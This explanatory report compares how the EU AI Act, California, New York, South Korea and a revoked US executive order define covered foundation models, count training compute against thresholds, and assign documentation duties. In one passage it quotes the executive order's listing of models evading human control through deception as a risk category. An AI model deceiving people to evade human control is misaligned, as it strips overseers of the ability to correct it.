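# Common definitions and thresholds for regulated foundation models, and their effect on documentation requirements

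## What are foundation models, and why would governments agree on which ones to regulate?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many different tasks. Examples include the models inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union, South Korea, California and New York have all passed laws that put extra duties on developers of the most capable foundation models. Much of what these laws require is documentation of how a developer built a model, what it tested and what risks it found. But the laws define covered models differently, so a company that offers one model in several markets must work out for each market whether the model is covered and what the company has to document.

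*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. In self-supervision, the training exercise comes from the data itself. For example, the model repeatedly guesses hidden words in sentences, and each guess is compared with the actual word. Because nobody has to label the data, developers can train on very large collections of text. They can then adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset, or by giving it written instructions. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, followed instructions well enough to do a passable job on many tasks that nobody had explicitly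 trained it for.

The Stanford group rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it hides that these models are unfinished. (The EU AI Act later used "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, for roughly the same thing.) That they are unfinished matters to regulators because any flaw in a model passes to everything built on it. Bommasani and colleagues observed that by 2021 almost all of the best language-processing models were adapted from one of a few foundation models, and that Google's search engine relied on one of these, BERT.

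As legal tests, though, "broad data" and "a wide range of tasks" are open to dispute. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on the most capable models, tried to be more precise by counting data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. That would include a large web crawl but not a weather archive. The paper still found none of the available definitions fully satisfying. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the same vagueness in the EU's legal definition by adding a numerical threshold, because the many companies that must assess their own models need a simple test.

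### The model and the system built on it

ChatGPT combines a foundation model with a chat window, standing instructions, filters and other software. The whole product is an AI system, and the EU AI Act puts separate duties on the providers of models and of systems. A clear distinction between the two is hard to find in published sources. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

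Their own proposal, which they limit to today's neural networks, defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and its architecture, which specifies how those numbers turn an input into an output. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects these parts. The model therefore includes the weights, which make up most of the parameters. It also includes a small add-on set of weights from fine-tuning, because the add-on changes the model's parameters and cannot work alone. It excludes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a company puts before every conversation, and any database the product searches for facts. A hand-written filter is also outside the model, but a filter with trained parameters of its own might count as part of it.

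Companies are no more consistent than legislators in distinguishing models from systems. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filtering in the product.

Distinguishing a model from the products built on it is useful in law because different companies often make them and know different things. The model's developer knows what data it was trained on and how the model behaved on its own in tests, while the product's developer knows the product's users, prompts and filters. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They had argued that explicit output was an inherent property of the model. The court looked at what they had added, including altered system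 prompts and the configuration of the safety constraints, and held them responsible.

A regulator can also target one layer when the problem is in the other. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly over personal data that OpenAI had used in training. The order applied to the service, but the data may already have influenced the model's parameters, which changes to the service could not alter. In the US, a settlement restricted access to the face database of Clearview AI, an American face-search company, but not its recognition algorithm, so the company could go on selling the algorithm. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the stored face data as personal data, and Clearview may not operate there. Sun and colleagues attribute these different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that a better definition would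 have changed the result.

### Training compute

A definition alone would cover small models as well as large ones, so legislators also need a way to rank models, preferably one that a developer can apply before training ends. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, typically one addition or one multiplication. Chipmakers use a similar term, FLOP/s, for speed in operations per second.

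For large language models of the common transformer design, a short rule gives an estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two come from the forward pass, in which the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. The other four come from the backward pass, which works back through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing language model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations because the computer needs gradients for the inputs as well as for the weights. The Commission's guidelines use the same rule and cite *Scaling Laws for Neural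 Language Models* (2020) for it.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes that a GPAI model carries systemic risk, but it is only about an eighth of the 10^26 operations at which California and New York start to classify a model as a frontier model.

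The rule multiplies a model's size by the amount of its training data, so a small model can have a higher compute figure than a bigger one. In the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule fits dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so counting all of them gives too high a figure. The rule also leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the passages the model reads. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* justifies the omission where the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) is much larger than a twelfth of the passage length. With a width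 of 12,000 and passages of 8,000 tokens, including this work would raise the estimate by about 6%. With passages of 144,000 tokens, it would double the estimate. The Commission's guidelines restate the condition with the number of parameters in place of the width, which looks like a mistake because practically any language model would then meet it.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, at a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%, so the true figure for the 100-billion-parameter model above could be on either side of 10^25.

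Neither method settles which compute to count. The European Commission wants developers to include the compute they use to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used for safety testing and for training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Another government could reasonably decide otherwise, and then two laws with the same compute threshold would cover different models.

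### Definition, threshold, duties

Every framework for regulating these models involves three separate choices. The definition sets what kind of model the rules cover. The threshold determines which of those models get extra attention. The duties are what a developer must do once its model is over the threshold.

A number cannot do the definition's job. The European Commission takes training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, as a sign that something is a GPAI model. Yet one of its own examples is a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is not a GPAI model if transcription is the only thing it does well. Compute measures how much work went into training, and a developer can put a great deal of work into a narrow tool. (It is also an imperfect proxy for capability, as the Commission concedes.)

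Governments that agree on a threshold may still impose different duties. For example, two could both choose 10^25 FLOP, but one could demand a confidential file and the other a public report. Howell and Ifayemi nevertheless recommended common definitions and thresholds in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, because they expected documentation rules to become more similar as a result.

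### What documentation is for

Howell and Ifayemi use "documentation" to mean information that a developer records for people outside the company. Two familiar forms are the model card, a short account of what a model is for and how it performed in tests, and the datasheet, which describes a dataset. Foundation models need such records more than most software does, because even their developers cannot fully explain how the models arrive at an output, and other companies build products on them for uses the developers may never have considered.

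Different readers use a model's documentation for different purposes. Regulators check whether the model complies with the law. Downstream developers, the companies that modify a model or build on it, need to choose between models and learn their limits, often to meet their own legal duties. Researchers compare models and look for risks that a company's tests missed. Members of the public, and the civil society groups that speak for them, use documentation to hold companies to account.

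A single document cannot serve every reader, because details that help a regulator may also reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines, recommends making most of the record public but allows developers to withhold details such as security vulnerabilities, especially where auditors can see them. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider keeps a technical file that the EU's AI Office can request, gives separate documentation to downstream companies, and publishes a summary of the training content.

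### The case for shared criteria

For developers, the clearest benefit of shared criteria is knowing which rules apply to them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that are unsure which frameworks and standards to follow, and cites catalogues of more than 200 US laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 related standards. Most of these have little to do with foundation models, so the totals overstate the problem here. But timing makes the uncertainty harder to manage. In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. A company therefore has to work out whether a model is covered while it is still planning the training run. With shared criteria, it would do this once instead of separately for each jurisdiction.

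Regulating the same models across countries also makes the resulting information comparable. If one model is just above a country's threshold and its closest rival is just below, a researcher or downstream company has full documentation for the first model but perhaps none for the second. Howell and Ifayemi argue that documentation is most useful when readers can compare it across models.

Governments gain too, because most of them oversee models that foreign companies built. Of the notable models of 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. A model can cause harm in a country that had no part in training it. If two regulators cover the same models, each has some chance of using what the other has learned, but if their coverage differs, the documentation one of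 them needs may not exist.

Companies may also engage in forum shopping, which means choosing a jurisdiction for its lenient rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this regulatory arbitrage and lists it among the problems that are harder to handle without coordination. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts the same behaviour inside the EU, where companies may seek out the most lenient of the national "sandboxes", which are supervised schemes for testing AI. Both sources are predicting from incentives, and neither counts foundation-model developers that have moved. The incentive to move is also weaker where the rules depend on where a model is marketed. A company based outside the EU has the same duties as a European one once it places a model on the EU market, so moving its headquarters does not remove them. It can still withhold the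 model from the EU or release it there later.

*Position* (2026), a paper supporting common technical protocols for AI governance, describes fragmented rules as a trade barrier that burdens small and medium-sized companies most and favours large incumbents. Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's philanthropic arm funded, compare this to the 1990s and early 2000s, when two incompatible mobile phone standards benefited Nokia, Qualcomm and Verizon and shut out small handset makers that could not afford to support both. The parallel is loose, because supporting a second network meant engineering a different phone, while a second documentation duty requires only another document. Few small firms train models using anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, so their savings would come mostly from building on existing models. Howell and Ifayemi point out that consistent documentation makes it easier to compare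 models from several countries and to comply with the law when building on one.

### The case for letting rules differ

Governments regulate AI for different reasons. Faveri and colleagues contrast the EU's emphasis on human rights with China's on national security and state values, and with Britain's practice of leaving AI to the existing regulator in each sector. A state that worries mainly about biological weapons might want to cover only a handful of the most capable models, while one that worries about discrimination or copyright has reason to cover many less capable models too. If both adopt the same threshold, it will cover the wrong set of models for at least one of them.

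The usual answer to this objection is that governments can share criteria without passing identical laws. Howell and Ifayemi treat consistency as a spectrum and call identical regulation an unreasonable aim. *Position* proposes a common machine-readable format for describing AI risk that would underlie different national laws without replacing them. On this view, two governments could share a definition and a method of counting compute but set different thresholds for different risks. This answers the objection fairly well, but it gives up some of the benefit of agreement, since a developer would calculate compute once and still have to check the result against several thresholds.

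While nobody knows which rule works, governments can learn from trying different ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts reduced regulatory experimentation among the costs of coordination, and judges it too early to assess in detail how the new laws in the EU, South Korea and California will affect risk. Fixing one threshold now would mean choosing it before those effects are known. But comparing the effects of different thresholds requires a common way of counting compute. Without one, an observer would struggle to separate the effect of a tenfold difference between California's and the EU's thresholds from the effect of counting differently. This is a good argument for agreeing early on how to count compute, but a poor one for agreeing on the threshold itself.

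Negotiation also takes time and may not bring in the governments that matter most. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, 62 signatories endorsed a statement in favour of international coordination, but Faveri and colleagues note that it had no specific follow-up mechanisms. The United States, where most notable models originate, did not sign, and neither did Britain.

The most serious worry is that governments that must agree will settle on the weakest rule any of them can accept. Howell and Ifayemi, who favour alignment, warn against this and want it to start from good practice instead, but nothing in the process guarantees that negotiators will do so. A stronger protection is to treat the common rule as a minimum and leave each government free to cover more models or ask for more information. This would mean more work for developers, because every additional requirement brings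 back some of the separate checking and paperwork that the shared rule was meant to remove.

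## Which models does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU AI Act has two levels of duties for foundation models. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) must have a copyright policy and, with some exceptions, document the model. Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A company has to work out whether its model is a GPAI model, whether it is on the EU market and whether it is classified as having systemic risk. Most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

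### What counts as a GPAI model

Under Article 3(63), a GPAI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The article does not specify how much generality is "significant", and the European Commission decided against listing the tasks a model must be able to perform because models and their uses vary too much.

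Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a model is a GPAI model if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text. Code counts as text. The Commission includes models that generate language because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also includes image and video models, which usually have a narrower range of abilities, because it considers their output varied enough to serve many different tasks.

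The figure of 10^23 comes from one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles. This recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission estimated that eight widely used models of about that size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The Commission raised the number after concluding that some of its original examples, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached even the higher figure and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

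The criterion is only indicative, and a model can meet it without being a GPAI model. Besides speech transcription, the European Commission's examples are a model that only reads text aloud and one that only turns lyrics into songs. A chess or weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not meet the criterion, because it does not generate language or turn text into images or video. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is a GPAI model if it is unusually versatile.

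The Commission does not apply this criterion entirely consistently. It treats a model that sharpens images as meeting the criterion because it generates images, although the criterion mentions only images generated from text. This does not change the outcome, since sharpening images is a narrow task. A model that transcribes, translates and summarises speech would be harder to classify than these examples, and the Commission leaves such models to case-by-case assessment.

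### Who the provider is, and when a model is on the market

The provider is whoever develops a GPAI model, or has another company develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. A company can place a model on the market by offering a download, giving customers access over the internet or putting the model inside its own chatbot or phone app. If it uploads the model to a public repository, the company is the provider, not the repository's host. The European Commission also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU.

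A model can also reach the EU through a customer's product. For example, an American developer might supply a model to another American company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The developer is then the model's provider, unless it had clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU. If it had, the company selling the product becomes the provider and has to meet the provider's duties for the model.

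The Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as part of a single model's lifecycle. Fine-tuning by the same provider, before or after release, does not create a new model. The provider must therefore keep the model's documentation up to date and continue counting compute after release, in case later training takes the model over a threshold.

### The systemic-risk tier

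Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

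Under Article 51, a model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. Because a provider needs to know whether its model qualifies before there is a finished model to test, the Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, but the capabilities it is meant to indicate rise with every advance at the frontier, so a model can exceed the threshold and still be well behind the leading models.

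The Commission can also bring in a model that used less compute if it decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Recital 111, in the copy provided by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, presents these individual decisions as a complement to the threshold. The criteria in *Annex XIII*, in the copy provided by the compliance company Prighter, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the compute, which can be indicated by cost, training time or energy use. The Commission must also consider what kinds of input and output the model handles, how it performs on benchmarks and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access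 to it.

Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Providers allocate computing resources before a large training run begins, so the European Commission expects them to estimate a model's cumulative compute at that stage. A provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and explaining the calculation. A provider with a lower estimate must monitor its compute during and after training. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway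 and fine the provider.

In the notification, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not belong in the upper tier, but it bears the burden of proof. It must supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of leaving the tier in late 2026 than it would have when legislators chose the threshold.

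Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model has been in the upper tier since it first met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

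### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

Lawyers disagree about whether a model belongs in the upper tier simply because it is among the most capable. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient. They concede that Article 51 seems to contradict this, since a model has to meet only one of its two conditions, and having high-impact capabilities is one of them. But they object that, on that reading, a leading model would count as systemically risky even if near-perfect guardrails prevented it from causing systemic harm. They therefore read Article 51 together with the definition in Article 3(65), so that the model must also pose a significant risk that can spread at scale.

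The European Commission puts a model in the upper tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. It accepts that there may be exceptions, because Article 52 allows a provider to argue that its model meets this requirement but poses no systemic risk. This gives Hacker and colleagues some support in the text. Their main disagreement with the Commission is over guardrails. The Commission refuses to treat a provider's existing or planned safeguards as grounds for leaving the tier, because the provider must keep assessing and reducing the underlying risk. The Commission's position seems more workable, because if good safeguards took a model out of the tier, its provider would no longer have to maintain and test them.

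The word "specific" in the definition is harder to interpret. If a "risk" is a category, such as help with cyberattacks, hardly any risk is specific to the most advanced models, because older ones pose the same kinds. Hacker and colleagues think the Act refers to the level of risk instead, since it defines risk as a combination of probability and severity and describes systemic risks as increasing with capability. For example, an older model might give someone a little help with a biological weapon while a frontier model gives much more, and that increase would make the risk systemic. Hacker and colleagues would have preferred a looser reading that included any risk from the leading models' abilities, even abilities that other models share. But they conclude that the narrower reading prevails, because Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and compute, which would make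 little sense if the term covered ordinary abilities such as producing text. The Commission's guidelines are also based on the narrower meaning.

A danger therefore does not count as systemic if it is about equally high in advanced and ordinary models. Hacker and colleagues give the example of non-frontier image models that people use to create fake nude pictures of others. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model loses its systemic-risk status because newer models have overtaken it, even though its risks and uses are unchanged. The compute presumption limits this problem in practice, because a model above 10^25 FLOP stays in the tier unless the Commission accepts that it should leave.

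They propose defining systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and stating separately which models have the extra duties. That second rule could use compute, benchmark scores or company size. Legislators could then openly defend a threshold as a way to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement, without implying that models below it are safe.

### Which compute counts

The European Commission counts compute differently for the two tiers. For the ordinary tier, a provider includes only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk tier, it includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a provider merges existing models or starts training from existing weights, the compute used to produce those models or weights also counts.

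Besides testing and the training of a parent model, providers can leave out the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, since they may be unable to tell it from other public data. They can also leave out failed experiments that taught their staff something but contributed nothing to the model directly, and auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so a provider cannot lower its total by using less precise arithmetic.

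These choices can decide whether a model is covered, as a hypothetical training budget shows:

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 1.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety testing | 0.2 × 10^24 | No |

The counted total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the synthetic data had come from a public collection, the total would be 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider would not have to notify anyone, although the model might be identical.

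Because the Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure, a provider could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true amount was as high as 1.04 × 10^25. The provider must record its method, assumptions and uncertainty, which the Commission can check when an estimate falls just short of the threshold.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Many companies fine-tune models that others have trained, and the Act does not specify when this makes them providers. The European Commission decided that they become providers only if their modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the downstream developer cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25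 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other GPAI model.

Suppose a company downloads a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. Using the rule C ≈ 6 × P × D, the original training took:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The company can therefore use up to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider. It trains the whole model on another 200 billion tokens, which takes:

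6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^11) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 1.3% of the original compute, so the company is not a provider. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, it would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original number, to become one.

The result changes if the company cannot find out how many tokens the developer used. The fallback threshold is then 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same modification uses two and a half times that amount. For any model above its tier's compute threshold, the fallback is lower than a third of the original compute. A downstream developer may therefore acquire new duties because the original developer did not disclose the figure, so it has good reason to ask for it.

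A larger modification could also move the model up a tier. If the company added 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it would pass the one-third mark. Because the original training counts too, the cumulative compute would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

A company that becomes a provider in the ordinary tier has to document only its modification and the new training data. If the original model already had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company takes on the upper tier's duties. A company that fine-tunes a model over the internet without holding the weights may not count as the modifier, since the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications were likely to reach the one-third compute threshold when it wrote the guidelines, but it chose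 the rule with larger modifications in mind.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source GPAI models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or downstream companies, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

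The conditions are stricter than everyday use of "open source" might suggest. The provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and its licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission once a product has a certain number of users, but it allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

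The provider must not make money from access to the model. It may charge for optional support, but it may not offer the model only on a website that carries paid advertisements, even if visitors pay nothing. Collecting users' personal data normally counts as payment, unless the provider needs the data solely for security.

The exemption for open models does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. An open model that crosses 10^25 FLOP therefore loses the exemption unless the Commission accepts that it poses no systemic risk.

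### The rules as of December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have changed the guidelines or the 10^25 figure. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no revised version. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended to 27 July 2026, still sets the figure at 10^25.

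Governments and experts have been asking for a change to the threshold for some time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, but by April 2026 it had not committed to making one. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

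It is less clear whether the Commission has designated any model under Annex XIII, as it does not seem to have officially announced a designation by early December 2026. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Until the list is available, outsiders have to infer which models are in the upper tier from compute estimates or providers' disclosures.

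Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. From that date, the European Commission could designate models and rule on providers' arguments, but it could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has also been able to demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

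The Commission's AI Office quickly began using these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU. Mätzler believes the office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for both tiers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and downstream companies, which could alert it to models whose providers never came forward. However, it has limited capacity to investigate such models. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

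Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission regards later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, so the later deadline appears to cover updates released in 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act postponed rules for some high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but enforcement against providers of GPAI models went ahead on schedule.

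## Which models do the United States, South Korea and other governments cover?

California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This threshold comes from a US executive order that is no longer in force. Each of the three laws adds its own conditions, and most other governments do not set a numerical threshold.

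### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The European Commission later took a similar position on systemic risk.

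The reporting duty depended on computing power and the type of training data, so no one had to judge those dangers to apply it. The order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied temporary ones until then. Under the temporary conditions, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, presumably because even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

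The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directs federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

Later laws kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations but not the separate one for biological models. In 2024 a developer would have had to report a protein model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations. The same model is far below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea, and it does not meet the EU's criterion for a GPAI model if it generates only protein sequences.

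### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

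The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

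California's statute does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data are private. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data would therefore report 1.1 × 10^26 in the EU, but could argue that it was below California's threshold of 10^26.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, including those who intend to use enough compute but have not yet done so, so coverage can begin before the model exists. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. All frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents, but only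 large ones must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

The revenue test is meant to spare smaller companies, though the legislature acknowledged in its findings that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of a developer's resources. A start-up can spend hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on training before it earns much revenue, and a small laboratory inside a large corporation counts as large from the beginning.

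California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider thresholds in international standards and follow any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would take a new law.

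### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially quite different from California's law. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. It also covered models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. A "large developer" was a company that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, including more than $5 million on one frontier model.

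An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 kept the compute threshold but removed the cost, spending and distillation tests, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the definitions of foundation model, frontier model and large frontier developer with ones worded almost identically to those in SB 53.

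Removing the cost test broadens the model definition, because models trained with 10^26 operations will stay covered even once cheaper computing brings their training cost below $100 million. Removing the distillation test narrows the definition by excluding smaller models that may have acquired much of a frontier model's ability with far fewer than 10^26 operations in their own training.

The New York law still differs from California's SB 53 in some ways. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit. Unlike SB 53, it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state that are doing academic research, along with a public-private research consortium called Empire AI.

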